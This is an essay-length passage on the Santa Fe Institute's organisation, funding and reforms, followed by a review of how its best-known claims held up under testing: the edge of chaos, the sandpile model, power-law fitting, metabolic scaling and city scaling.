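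If Crutchfield's experience is typical, a visit does little to change how people work. The institute brings together people who are already willing to collaborate and gives them time to find each other. Crutchfield had lacked both at Berkeley, where he mostly saw the colleagues he needed at conferences on the other side of the country, and where senior physicists told him to choose between theory and experiment. One of the few rules at Santa Fe was that officemates had to work on different problems or be at different career stages. An administrator told Dillon that she had been drawn into a common project partly by overhearing her officemate.

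The disciplines did not influence each other equally. Solé said that physics had helped him a great deal with biology, but that biology had hardly affected the way he did physics. He expected this to change as biologists developed more theory. Physics, computer science and mathematics also supplied 19 of the 26 researchers and students whose fields Li Vigni counted in the institute's 2001 bulletin. The psychologist Mirta Galesic told him in 2016 that she had long been embarrassed about her "soft" subject, until she decided that studying people was harder than rocket science.

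### Goldberg's reforms and Gell-Mann's complaint

Ellen Goldberg, who became president the year after the critical *Scientific American* article, had taken no part in founding the institute and thought this helped her see its weaknesses. She told Dillon she was surprised that an institute famous for showing how order arises without a leader was run from the top down. The scientists had no say in how it worked, and the people in charge were remote from the research. Senior members wrote all the grant applications.

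Goldberg let researchers write their own applications and gave them more responsibility generally. Several administrators told Dillon that the institute had become more "bottom-up" and now ran smoothly, and the chief financial officer praised her for letting him make his own decisions. They all worked for her, though, and Dillon had no interviews from before the change to compare with theirs.

He did hear one complaint repeatedly, mostly from administrators. Because nobody had a clearly defined role, some decisions took longer than necessary and people sometimes missed important conversations. The new freedom probably had a drawback for the scientists as well. A researcher who writes his own application can pursue a question that doesn't interest his seniors, but he must also deal with agencies that ask whether he is a physicist or a biologist, which was one of the founders' grievances.

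In *Analytic work at Santa Fe. Integrative workshop*, an interview recorded in October 1997, Gell-Mann said that the institute had no departments and would never have any, but that groups had formed anyway, each with its own vocabulary, notation and leaders. He thought they interacted much less than they should, and he wanted people to move more freely between computer models and mathematical analysis. He had some hope for the next summer's integrative workshop, provided the organizers handled it better than the previous one and people listened instead of "speaking at one another".

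His complaint shows that abolishing departments does not remove what makes them insular. People who work closely together develop their own shorthand, which becomes harder for outsiders to understand as it becomes more useful to the group. Four years later, Dillon thought that most of the researchers could talk to each other because they all used similar mathematics, but he admitted that he did not know the projects well enough to be sure, and Gell-Mann knew them much better. The institute was also growing quickly. Crutchfield told Dillon he was worried because he no longer knew everybody in the building, as he had until about eighteen months earlier.

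In 1997 the institute had also just decided to have no long-term senior posts. In another part of the Web of Stories interview, Gell-Mann approved of the institute having given up the idea of a large permanent staff, which it could never have afforded and which would have made it less adaptable. But he called the new decision "silly". He argued that somebody must still be there when a research contract ends, that ideas need time to develop, and that few professors will leave a senior university post without the prospect of a fairly long stay. He also thought that age is less of a disadvantage in work that joins fields than in mathematics or particle theory.

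The argument continued in 2001, when some researchers told Dillon that more resident posts, or even tenure, would make collaborations longer and better. Others said the constant stream of visitors made the institute productive, and feared it would stagnate with more permanent staff. Tax filings in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer suggest that the institute has since moved towards Gell-Mann's position in practice. Geoffrey West, Gell-Mann's interviewer, and Jennifer Dunne, the vice president for science, have no tenure but are listed among its best-paid employees in every year from 2014 to 2024. Salaries came to about $8.0 million in 2024, or 47% of all spending, even though the institute relies on visitors.

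### A discipline or a platform

Li Vigni has the largest body of interviews on complexity science. He interviewed 170 people in Europe and the United States, 115 of them complexity scientists, and visited about a dozen institutes. He had argued in an earlier article that the Santa Fe Institute failed to turn complexity into a new discipline. He defines a discipline as a field whose members can train and then employ their own successors because it has its own degrees, textbooks, journals, societies and jobs.

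Li Vigni found only a handful of master's courses in complexity science, even fewer PhD programmes and not many handbooks. Some of the institute's members launched a journal called *Complexity*, but his interviewees preferred to publish in more prestigious specialized journals. Only six of the 115 scientists still believed in a discipline of complexity, and five of the six were what he calls scientific entrepreneurs, people who raise money and set up institutes. The founders had wanted a discipline and planned a graduate school to go with it. Their successors were still looking for a general theory of complex adaptive systems until the mid-1990s. They officially gave it up after the bad press of 1995 and turned to narrower theories, for example of ageing or the growth of cities.

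This failure mostly harms young researchers. Li Vigni reports that researchers who have spent time at a complexity institute may struggle to find a permanent job, because they have to persuade a physics department, for example, that their work on society contains enough physics. The "complexity" label can be a handicap even for established scientists. A biophysicist in Cologne recalled a discussion about whether to put the word in a project's title, in which everybody said it was too oversold.

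Li Vigni's idea of a platform explains why people still keep coming. Specialists share tools, money and prestige on the platform before they go back to their own fields, where many of them are in a minority. Quantitative geographers, for example, apply computer models to the growth of cities, and other geographers criticize them for oversimplifying. At a complexity institute they find physicists and biologists who use the same methods and don't need convincing. The geographers go home with better tools and more confidence. The vagueness of "complex system" also helps, because a cell biologist and an economist can meet without first agreeing on what they are studying.

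Computational epidemiology shows a platform at its best. In the 2000s a few physicists who specialized in networks began modeling epidemics. Public health officials were at first reluctant to treat them as colleagues, but some of the models predicted well, the physicists got to know the officials, and a number of them gradually won acceptance. For that they needed a place to develop the methods and then a field that would use them, but not a department of complexity.

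This case makes it doubtful that becoming a discipline was the right measure of the institute's results. The founders complained that departments cut scientists off from each other, and a successful department of complexity would have been another such department, perhaps with a vocabulary even harder for outsiders to follow than those of the groups that worried Gell-Mann. It would be better for the institute's methods to spread into biology or economics until nobody remembers where they came from, though the institute would then get little credit.

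The measure is fair for careers. An institute that takes on young researchers for up to three years depends on other employers to hire them afterwards, and if those employers distrust the label, the researchers bear the risk. Even Newman, one of Santa Fe's most successful members, lamented to Dillon that his time there was almost up. The institute now addresses the problem directly. At its 2025 conference for 53 postdoctoral researchers, an academic careers adviser covered job interviews and cover letters, and there was a discussion of how to ask big questions before getting tenure instead of after.

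A weakness of the platform idea is that it is hard to see what would count against it. If scientists come when there is money and stay away when there is none, the platform could be a useful meeting place or a passing fashion. Li Vigni suggests that the term would also describe cognitive science and his own field, the social study of science and technology, though he says this is speculation. To tell a useful platform from a fashion, one would have to look at what visitors took home and whether anyone there kept using it.

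### The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna

By about 2010 there were more than sixty complexity institutes worldwide, many of them inspired by Santa Fe. Some learned from it directly. Michel Morvan, who directed the Lyon institute, was an external professor at Santa Fe from 2004 to 2013. If the strains at Santa Fe came only from its own history, such as its shortage of money or its founders' personalities, younger institutes might have escaped them.

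Dario Feliciangeli of the University of Vienna studied the city's Complexity Science Hub, which opened in 2015, through documents, interviews and participant observation. In *Living in Complexity*, a paper presented at a conference in 2026, he concludes that the hub largely continues the kind of complexity science associated with Santa Fe, and that its main novelty is the way it presents its usefulness to society. The Santa Fe founders also hoped to help with social problems, but they described their institute mainly as a home for basic science.

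Scientists at the hub find the looseness of the field both an opportunity and a difficulty. They often struggle to "feel at home" in complexity science, but they still define themselves in opposition to ordinary academic life. Li Vigni heard something similar in Paris and Santa Fe, from people who did not want to belong to a discipline of complexity and were not entirely comfortable in their own disciplines. Feliciangeli's abstract gives no numbers, so it is impossible to say how common the feeling is or whether it drives people away. But scientists at a hub founded three decades later, in another country, have some of the same trouble, which suggests it comes with the type of institute.

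### Who pays for an institute of visitors

The institute's budget passed $1 million in 1988 and had settled at around $12 million by the early 2000s, according to Li Vigni's reading of its bulletins and annual reports. It stayed near that level for about twenty years, with spending between $10 million and $13 million in every year from 2013 to 2021, and reached $17.0 million in 2024. American prices rose by more than 70% between 2002 and 2024, so the 2024 budget was worth less than $12 million had been in 2002.

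Revenue has been much less steady than spending. These are the figures from the tax filings, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 48.9 |
| 2020 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 47.0 |
| 2021 | 57.8 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| 2022 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 83.1 |
| 2023 | 9.2 | 16.7 | 49.6 |
| 2024 | 51.8 | 17.0 | 84.4 |

The two exceptional years, 2021 and 2024, brought in 46% of the institute's revenue from 2013 to 2024. The losses in 2022 and 2023 probably look worse than they were. American charities generally record a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it, so the institute may have been spending money it had already counted. Net assets fell by $33.5 million in 2023, but that year's loss accounts for only $7.4 million of the drop. The rest must come from an adjustment outside ordinary income and spending, such as a change in the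 value of a pledge.

Gifts and grants made up 91% of revenue in 2024. The summary figures put federal grants and private gifts together, so they do not show how much still comes from the government. The reserves help only in part. If the institute could invest all $84.4 million and spend 5% a year, it would have

0.05 × $84.4 million ≈ $4.2 million,

or a quarter of what it spent in 2024. The real figure is lower, because some of the assets are buildings. The institute has to raise most of its budget afresh every year.

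A bad year for donors can therefore hurt. In an early 2011 newsletter, the Santa Fe Institute (2011) reported "incredible belt tightening" and said it had nothing left to trim from its budget. It added that cutting costs could only be a short-term tactic and that the fundamental issue was the revenue base. The institute later stopped publishing its bulletin for economic reasons, after forty issues.

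One remedy was the Business Network, a membership programme that gives companies access to the institute's researchers. In 2011 it had just added an exploratory membership for newcomers. The Santa Fe Institute's *Business Network meeting explores innovation in natural and technological systems* (2013) describes a meeting in Austin where W. Brian Arthur and the former faculty chair Doug Erwin spoke to about a hundred executives, investors, artists, musicians and reporters. The institute now runs an Applied Complexity Network with its own director. Membership fees probably count as programme services in the tax filings. Programme services earned between $1.1 million and $2.1 million a year from 2013 to 2024, which would not have covered salaries in any recent year.

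Private donors can pay for research that public agencies find hard to place. Since 2022, a fund from donor Hank Schuyler has given ten postdoctoral fellows up to $15,000 per project. Kerice Doten-Snitker is using her grant to find out why some cities of the Holy Roman Empire admitted Jewish migrants between about 1000 and 1700 while others did not. She told the newsletter that the project would otherwise have been very difficult to fund because it falls between history and sociology. External faculty, not the donor, review the applications, which protects the choice of projects better than a gift for a subject the donor has picked, such as Citicorp's money for economics.

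Donors may also influence an institute through its board. The McKinnon Family Foundation gave the Santa Fe Institute $2.8 million between 2019 and 2024, the most of any foundation whose grants the website Grantable has compiled from tax filings. An Ian McKinnon was vice chair of the institute's board in 2024. Big donors sit on the boards of most American charities, and the filings contain no evidence that he steered the research. But a president who has to replace three-quarters of the budget every year has a strong reason to keep big donors interested, and the easiest way is to favour subjects they care about.

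Public money can distort research in the same way. The European Commission spent more than €100 million on complex systems between 2004 and 2015. An official in Brussels told Li Vigni that the field had sometimes looked "sexy" enough to attract applicants who falsely claimed to have ideas from complexity science. The number of complexity institutes worldwide grew from about twenty in 2001 to sixty in 2010 and then levelled off, and some appear to have become inactive since.

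## Tests of the institute's best-known claims

The institute's most ambitious promise was a unified theory of complex systems, but by 1995 several of its own scientists no longer believed in it. Horgan's *Scientific American* article *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995) made their doubts public. The institute then had six full-time researchers in Santa Fe, about fifty external faculty and a yearly budget of $5 million.

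### Horgan's article and the replies

John Holland had made the most practical version of the promise. In a lecture about two years earlier, he had said that the general principles of complex adaptive systems would point to ways of dealing with trade balances, AIDS, mental health and computer viruses. Horgan considered him one of the more modest people in the field.

Jack Cowan, the mathematical biologist on the institute's board, complained of "tremendous hype". He described a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers notice that their program's output looks like something in biology or physics and then treat the program as a model of that thing, though the likeness is usually an accident. Philip Anderson had a different objection. He had argued since 1972 that each level of nature needs its own laws, so psychology is not just applied biology, nor biology applied chemistry. If he was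 right, a principle that works for molecules need not work for markets. Melanie Mitchell, a former student of Holland's who worked at the institute, said she didn't even know what a unified theory would mean.

John Maynard Smith, whose phrase "fact-free science" comes from the same article, recalled that on his last visit to the institute a fact came up only when he mentioned one, which his hosts thought in rather bad taste. The institute's bulletin printed a friendlier exchange from a debate that year, which Harper (1996) quoted on a mailing list. When Maynard Smith complained that he could spend a whole week in Santa Fe without hearing a fact, Stuart Kauffman answered, "Now that's a fact!" Kauffman, a former student of Maynard Smith, admitted to Horgan that at some point he could no longer tell research on artificial life from clever computer games.

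W. Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration. They surely added some, but Holland made his claims himself, in a lecture, and the physicist Per Bak told Horgan that complexity research would soon make economics and psychology as rigorous as particle physics. Murray Gell-Mann agreed with the critics on one point. He thought ordinary physics already explained how order can arise, without a new force of nature.

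Horgan's article is good evidence of what people at the institute thought, but it contains few tests of their results. In a later post, *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?*, he listed information theory, chaos theory and fractals among the fashions that had boomed and then faded. An idea can go out of fashion because it was wrong or because it became standard knowledge, and every mobile phone still uses information theory. The promised unified theory is too vague to test, but some of the more specific claims people made along the way can be tested.

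### The edge of chaos

The "edge of chaos" is the border between conditions too orderly for anything new to happen, as in a crystal, and conditions too random for anything to last, as in a hot gas. The claim is that systems process information best at this border. The physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase in the late 1980s.

He and Christopher Langton, the institute's leading advocate of artificial life, worked with cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of cells each hold a 0 or a 1, and at every step all the cells change together by one rule. Suppose that each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. This table contains the whole rule:

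| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Langton's lambda is the share of 1s in the bottom row, here 4/8 = 0.5. With more than two states per cell, it is the share of outputs that differ from one chosen resting state. At a lambda of 0, every cell turns to 0 after one step and stays there. Langton drew random rules for two-dimensional grids while raising lambda in small steps. The grids froze at low values, then showed repeating cycles, then long-lived irregular patterns, and finally appeared random. He compared the change to melting and called the value where it occurs the critical lambda.

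He argued that rules capable of complex computation should lie near the critical value, because a computer has to both store information and move it. Frozen patterns store information but cannot move it, and random patterns scramble it.

Langton had measured how rules behave, but not whether they could compute anything. Packard tested this in 1988. Each cell in his automata responded to seven cells, itself and three on either side, so a rule had 2⁷ = 128 entries and there were 2¹²⁸ possible rules, far too many to try. The task was to decide whether more than half the cells in the starting row were 1s. If so, the whole row should end as 1s, and otherwise as 0s. An automaton has no counter, and information from one end of the row has to reach the other through many small local changes.

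Packard searched for good rules with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection:

1. Create a population of random rules, spread evenly over all values of lambda.
2. Run every rule on many random starting rows, and score it by the share of cells that end with the correct value.
3. Delete the rules with the lowest scores.
4. Fill the gaps with new rules, each of which combines parts of two surviving rules and has a few entries flipped at random.
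5. Repeat for 100 generations.

Norman Packard had estimated that the border between order and chaos lay near lambdas of 0.25 and 0.80. After 100 generations, about two-thirds of the cellular automaton rules lay in those two regions, and he concluded that evolution tends to select rules at the edge of chaos.

In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield repeated the experiment as closely as they could. They used 100 rules, rows of 149 cells and 300 starting rows for each rule, and ran the whole process thirty times. Of the 3,000 rules in the final generations, only five lay in Packard's critical regions. The rest gathered in the middle, with peaks near 0.43 and 0.57.

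They also explained why this had to happen. If a rule's table has more 0s than 1s, the rule will reduce the number of 1s in some starting rows that have a narrow majority of 1s. Once the 1s are a minority, a rule that otherwise works correctly will turn the whole row to 0s, which is the wrong answer. The same argument works with 0 and 1 exchanged, so a rule that does well on this task must have a lambda close to 0.5. The best rule that anyone in the dispute knew, which three mathematicians had designed by hand for another purpose, has a lambda of exactly 0.5 and scored about 0.98. None of the evolved rules passed 0.95.

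The hand-made rule has a lambda of 0.5, which lies in the middle of the chaotic region on Packard's curve, yet it does not behave chaotically. Lambda therefore indicates roughly how rules behave on average, but it is a poor guide to any particular rule.

The two peaks had a different cause. In each run the genetic algorithm found a crude shortcut, such as expanding any large block of 1s and otherwise turning everything to 0. Such rules make fewer mistakes when lambda is slightly below 0.5, and their mirror images make fewer when it is slightly above. The shortcut that appeared first took over the population and kept the algorithm from finding anything better.

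Mitchell and her co-authors could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they could only guess why his rules had clustered where they did. He had added new random rules during the runs and used a much higher mutation rate, which might have kept his population from settling near 0.5. In a companion paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber rejected the strong claim that any rule capable of complex computation must lie near the critical lambda. The weaker claim, about the average behaviour of rules, was too vague to test. They left open whether computing power peaks at some other kind of transition, and Crutchfield had earlier found an abrupt jump of this sort in a simple equation at the onset of chaos. Mitchell told Horgan that the idea was "a moving target" and that its defenders met criticism by changing their definition.

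The claim about evolution has a separate weakness. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a member of the institute's external faculty, argues in the online notebook *The Edge of Chaos*, last updated in April 2025, that natural selection rewards actions that help an organism survive and reproduce, not the flow of information as such. A bacterium needs to digest lactose when there is no other food, and it gains nothing from genes that pass along as much information as possible.

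Machine learning researchers still actively study a more modest form of the idea. In reservoir computing, engineers feed a signal into a fixed random network and train only the layer that reads the result. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, review work by Carroll, who found that such networks can perform best when they are far from the edge of chaos. They also report that in networks whose internal connections are trained too, the error on new data is usually lowest when training first carries the network from order into chaos. *Design principles for optoelectronic light-scattering reservoir computing at the edge of chaos* (2026) describes a device based on scattered light, the third kind of physical hardware in which experimenters have reported the edge-of-chaos effect.

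Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained copies of the small language model GPT-2 on the output of different cellular automata, then froze the models' inner layers and tested them on visual puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on complex automata generally did better than models trained on simple ones, but some of the most chaotic rules gave poor results. The edge in this study is a property of the training data, measured mainly by how well the data could be compressed, whereas Packard's claim concerned the system that does the computing. The newer studies support the view that an intermediate regime often helps, but they do not reestablish a general law.

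### Self-organized criticality and the sandpile

Some people considered Bak's idea the leading candidate for a unified theory. He published it with Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld in 1987, when all three worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Bak later joined the Santa Fe faculty.

A material at a critical point, such as a magnet on the verge of losing its magnetism, fluctuates at every scale at once, from a few atoms to the whole sample. Normally an experimenter must set the temperature very exactly to get it there. Bak and his colleagues proposed that some systems reach such a point on their own, which is why they called the idea self-organized criticality. They illustrated it with a computer model of a sandpile on a square grid:

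1. Drop one grain on a square.
2. If the square now holds four or more grains, it topples: it loses four, and each of its four neighbours gains one. Grains that go over the edge of the grid are lost.
3. If a neighbour now holds four or more, it topples too. Continue until every square has fewer than four.
4. Count the topplings, which are the size of the avalanche. Then drop the next grain.

In this small example, a single grain lands on the central square of a pile of nine:

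| Stage | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grain lands | 1 3 1 | 2 3 3 | 0 2 1 |
| A grain lands in the centre | 1 3 1 | 2 4 3 | 0 2 1 |
| The centre topples | 1 4 1 | 3 0 4 | 0 3 1 |
| The top middle square topples | 2 0 2 | 3 1 4 | 0 3 1 |
| The right middle square topples | 2 0 3 | 3 2 0 | 0 3 2 |

The avalanche has a size of three, and two grains have fallen off the edge. Toppling the right-hand square before the top one would have produced the same final pile. If the same grain had landed in the bottom left corner, nothing would have moved.

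On a large grid, after many grains, the pile reaches a state in which the next grain may do nothing or may set off an avalanche across the whole grid. The prediction is that avalanche sizes follow a power law,

probability of an avalanche of size s ∝ 1 / s^τ

where τ (tau) is a fixed number. If τ were 1.2, avalanches ten times as large would be about sixteen times rarer, whether one compared sizes 10 and 100 or sizes 1,000 and 10,000. No size is typical. Bak saw the same pattern in earthquakes, stock-market movements, extinctions and brain waves, and concluded that "there must be a theory here". One attraction was that a stock-market crash or a mass extinction would need no special cause, since the same small push that usually does nothing would occasionally bring down the pile.

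In the late 1980s, Sidney Nagel and his colleagues at the University of Chicago measured avalanches in piles of real sand and found no power law. The piles mostly sat still and then collapsed in large slides. Sand has momentum, which Bak's model leaves out. A slope has to become fairly steep before it starts to slide, but once the grains are moving they don't stop until it is much shallower, so small avalanches are rare. Jaeger and Nagel pointed out in a review, *Physics of the Granular State*, that granular materials are hard to classify as either solids or liquids. Bak answered that other experiments with sand had confirmed his model.

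The best experiment, reported in *Nature* in 1996 by Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and several co-workers, found that a pile of long rice grains behaved as Bak predicted and a pile of rounder grains did not. Long grains have more friction and pack in ways that keep them from gathering speed. The result confirmed the theory for one kind of rice but contradicted Bak's boldest claim, that details don't matter. *Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality* (2003) also found a power law in a larger, three-dimensional pile, with τ at about 1.21, up to a cut-off that depended on the size of the pile.

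Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, sort the claims made for the theory. They think the evidence is getting closer to confirming the narrowest, that some natural systems bring themselves to a critical point, though at the time only computer models had confirmed it beyond dispute. Broader claims, both long known to be wrong, are that self-organized criticality causes all fractals in nature (shapes that look alike at every scale) or all power laws. The broadest claim, that history is unpredictable because the world is in a critical state, is mostly speculation.

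The original papers had more than 6,600 citations by then, though some physicists in Bak's own field avoided mentioning the idea. Its greatest success outside theory has been in the study of hot, electrically charged gases, where researchers used it to organize their observations of solar flares and of bursts of energy in fusion experiments. The sandpile has also become a subject in pure mathematics. *Symmetry Emergence in Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) concerns the fractal patterns in certain stable piles. *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model* (2026) concerns ways of intervening in the pile. After almost forty years the model is plainly a durable result, but the institute can claim little credit for it because Bak and his colleagues built it at Brookhaven.

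### A proper test for power laws

Much of the excitement about criticality rested on charts. If a quantity follows a power law, plotting its size against its frequency on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. Researchers therefore plotted their data this way, drew a line through the points and concluded that they had found a power law. Some also concluded that the system was in a critical state. In *The Genealogy of Complexity* (2021), a book outline he put online, Shalizi calls this second step a plain logical error, because critical systems produce power laws but so do many other processes. He thinks physicists were prone to such mistakes because their training left out statistics, which theorists never had to learn since experimenters analysed the data.

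The usual way to estimate a power law's exponent, fitting a line to a chart of frequencies, can be badly wrong. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested it in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007, published in a journal in 2009) on 10,000 whole numbers that a computer had generated from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The method gave an exponent of about 1.5. With an exponent of 2.5, values at least ten times as large are about 32 times rarer, but with an exponent of 1.5 they are only about three times rarer. An insurer who made this error with earthquake sizes would expect far too many very large earthquakes.

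The replacement has three steps. The first is to estimate the exponent, here α (alpha), from the values themselves:

α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

where ln is the natural logarithm, m is the smallest value from which the power law is supposed to hold, and n is the number of values at or above m. Suppose, with far too few data for real use, that the values are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and that m is 1. The logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which add up to 4.16, so α = 1 + 4/4.16 ≈ 1.96. A further procedure finds m from the data.

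This formula always gives an answer, even for data that do not follow a power law. The second step is therefore to measure how far the data stray from the fitted curve and compare this with artificial data sets drawn from that curve. If fewer than one in ten of the artificial sets strays as far, the test rejects the power law. The third step compares the fit with that of rival curves, such as the log-normal, which describes quantities that grow by random percentages and can look nearly straight on the same kind of chart. Data that pass all three steps are consistent with a power law, and Clauset and his co-authors warn that one can rarely conclude more.

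They applied the test to 24 data sets that earlier researchers had said were power laws. Seventeen passed the second step, though for many of these a rival curve fitted about as well. The seven that failed included earthquakes, forest fires and personal wealth. The earthquake result did not refute Bak's theory, because a power law with a cut-off at the largest sizes fitted the data better, and any finite sandpile has such a cut-off too. But it led careful authors to stop treating a straight line as proof.

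### Metabolism and body size

The institute's scaling laws are also power laws, but they relate two quantities, such as an animal's weight and its energy use, rather than describing how common each size is. The test above therefore does not apply to them directly.

In 1932 the Swiss-born biologist Max Kleiber found that the energy an animal uses at rest rises roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. A mouse weighs about 30 grams and a large bear about 300 kilograms, or 10,000 times as much. Kleiber's rule gives the bear

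10,000^(3/4) = 1,000

times the mouse's metabolism. Before Kleiber, most biologists had expected a power of 2/3, because animals lose heat through their skin, and surface area grows as volume to the power 2/3. That would give about 464 times. Either way each gram of bear burns much less energy than each gram of mouse, a tenth as much on Kleiber's rule and about a twentieth on the older one.

Nobody had convincingly explained the 3/4 exponent until 1997, when Geoffrey West, then a physicist at Los Alamos, and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published an explanation in *Science*. West says an administrator at the Santa Fe Institute introduced him to the two ecologists, who had been looking for a physicist. The institute has a better claim to credit for this work than for the sandpile.

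Their explanation concerns the blood vessels. They assumed that the vessels branch again and again until they reach every part of the body, that the smallest vessels, the capillaries, are the same size in all mammals, and that evolution has kept the work of pumping to a minimum. Let N be the number of capillaries. Metabolism is proportional to N, since each capillary delivers the same amount of oxygen. To waste no energy, the total cross-section of the vessels should stay the same at every level of branching, so it is also proportional to N. The length of the largest vessels depends on the width of the body they serve, which is proportional to N^(1/3). Most of the blood is in the large vessels, so

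blood volume ∝ N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3)

Blood volume is a fixed share of body mass M, so M ∝ N^(4/3), where N is the number of capillaries, and therefore N ∝ M^(3/4). An animal with 1,000 times as many capillaries has 10,000 times the mass, as in the example of the bear.

Critics first challenged the measurements. In 2001 Peter Dodds, Daniel Rothman and Joshua Weitz, then at MIT, reanalysed the data and found no good reason to prefer 3/4 to 2/3, especially for mammals under ten kilograms. In 2003 the biologists Craig White and Roger Seymour analysed 619 species of mammal. They corrected for body temperature, left out species that were probably not metabolically at rest, such as cattle, which are always digesting, and got an exponent of 2/3. Defenders of West's theory replied that most mammals are small, so a simple fit mostly reflects mice and shrews. When Van Savage and others averaged the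 species within each band of size, so that every band counted equally, they got an exponent close to 3/4.

Other critics attacked the mathematics. In 2004 the Polish biologists Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski argued that the model's assumptions contradict each other for animals of finite size. Brown, West and Enquist replied the next year that their critics had misunderstood the model. In 2008 Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana supported part of the criticism by showing that the model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal, because in small bodies the small vessels hold a substantial share of the blood. For the sizes of real mammals it predicts about 0.81, which is further from the measurements than 3/4.

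Two years later, with Tom Kolokotrones, the same three reported in *Nature* that the relation between mass and metabolism in mammals curves upwards on logarithmic axes instead of following a pure power law, so the exponent is lower among small mammals and higher among large ones. This explains much of the disagreement, since researchers with different samples had measured different parts of one curve. The original model does not fit the curve, but a version with different assumptions about blood flow can. The 3/4 rule is weaker still outside mammals. A 2010 study that Brown co-wrote found that metabolism rises faster than mass in bacteria and roughly in proportion to mass in single-celled organisms such as amoebae.

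The work on biological scaling still gives a good rough description of large differences in size among mammals, but its theory needs repairs to match the details. Shalizi's outline, drafted in 2003, lists biological scaling as a "possible" success of the physicists' move into other sciences. In 2021 he added that the study of networks, another doubtful case, had proved a success, but he added nothing similar about scaling.

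### Cities

In 2007 West, who was by then the institute's president, Luís Bettencourt and three others carried the method over to cities. They found that wages, economic output and patents grow faster than population, typically as its power 1.15 or so. If a city's population doubles, its output rises by a factor of

2^1.15 ≈ 2.22

and output per head by 2.22/2 ≈ 1.11, or 11%. A city with twice the population of one that produces $50,000 per person would thus produce about $55,500 per person. (Popular accounts often say 15%, which confuses the exponent with the percentage.) Crime and disease grow in a similar way. Roads, cables and petrol stations grow more slowly than population, with an exponent of around 0.85, so a city of twice the size needs about 10% less of them per person. Bettencourt later derived exponents near these values from a model in which people gain from meeting each other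 and pay for the journeys.

In 2011 Shalizi reanalysed the American figures for output and income. His main objection was to plotting a city's total output against its population. Even if output per head varied at random between $40,000 and $60,000, regardless of city size, such a chart would show an almost perfect line, because a city of five million produces more than a town of fifty thousand whatever its residents earn. When Shalizi plotted output per head instead, size accounted for relatively little of the variation between cities, and other curves fitted as well as the power law did. Most of the remaining advantage of large cities disappeared once he allowed for their share of specialized, highly paid service industries.

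The defence is that the law describes an average, and that individual cities lie above or below it for their own reasons. Bettencourt and his colleagues treat these departures as informative, for instance about which cities do well for their size. Large cities may also attract finance and research because they are large, so their mix of industries may itself be an effect of size. This possibility weakens Shalizi's objection, but economists have long argued for it, which makes the finding less new.

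Researchers also disagreed about how to define a city. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues in London drew the boundaries of towns in England and Wales in thousands of different ways, by population density and by commuting, and found in 2015 that the exponents changed with the boundaries. They found little sign that city size raised incomes. Bettencourt and José Lobo replied in 2016 using a uniform definition of urban areas across western Europe. They granted that a single country has too few large cities for firm conclusions, but they found the expected pattern when they pooled the countries.

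The objection that matters most to a mayor is that all these exponents come from comparing many cities in the same year, so they may not show how one city changes as it grows. In 2018 Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy tracked traffic delays in American cities over several decades and found that individual cities did not follow the line that comparisons between cities suggest. Bettencourt and others replied that one must first separate a city's own growth from changes that affect the whole country. That is reasonable, but it means the 11% does not predict what will happen to a particular city that doubles in size. It is well established that large cities tend to be more productive, but not that a single exponent describes this tendency everywhere.

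### Who found the errors

People with ties to the institute did much of the refuting. Mitchell and Peter Hraber worked there when they reran Packard's experiment with Crutchfield, a member of its external faculty. The institute paid for some of the research and issued it as a working paper, and the three thanked Langton and Packard for their help. Aaron Clauset worked at the institute when he wrote the test for power laws with Shalizi, who had spent five years there as a student and postdoctoral fellow, and Mark Newman, who had been a research professor there. Savage and Fontana, who found the faults in the theory of metabolism, had also worked there.

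Outsiders did the experiments with sand and rice, as one would expect of an institute without laboratories. Its members could check a computer program or reanalyse data, but physical experiments had to be done elsewhere. The criticisms of the mammal data also came largely from biologists outside the institute, who knew which animals had been digesting food when they were measured.

The institute does not seem to have punished its critics. Mitchell was still writing from there in 2025, and Shalizi, who has been as hard on the field as anyone, says he is proud to be on the external faculty and calls the institute something like a spiritual home. The institute's press has reprinted the 1993 paper in *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. In his introduction to the reprint, *Life and Computation*, Ackley presents the affair as a story in three acts (Langton's guess, Packard's support for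 it and the failure to replicate) and thinks that science worked as it should. Such criticism is probably easier because most members have salaries elsewhere, so an external professor who offends the institute would lose the title and some visits but keep their job.

This is a strength, but the speed of correction varied, from five years for the edge of chaos to twenty for the habit of identifying power laws by eye from a chart. Researchers are also more likely to check famous claims, so the record contains little about the reliability of the institute's ordinary papers.

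The corrections also spread less widely than the claims. Al Gore praised Bak's sandpile model in a best-seller, but no comparable book told the public about the rice-pile experiments. Shalizi bet in his notebook on the edge of chaos that news of the idea's problems would never spread as fast or as far as the idea had. The study of language models by Zhang and colleagues supports his prediction. It cites the 1993 paper by Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield as evidence that rules near the edge of chaos are better at complex tasks, which is the conclusion they wrote it to dispute.

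## Results that people outside the institute still use

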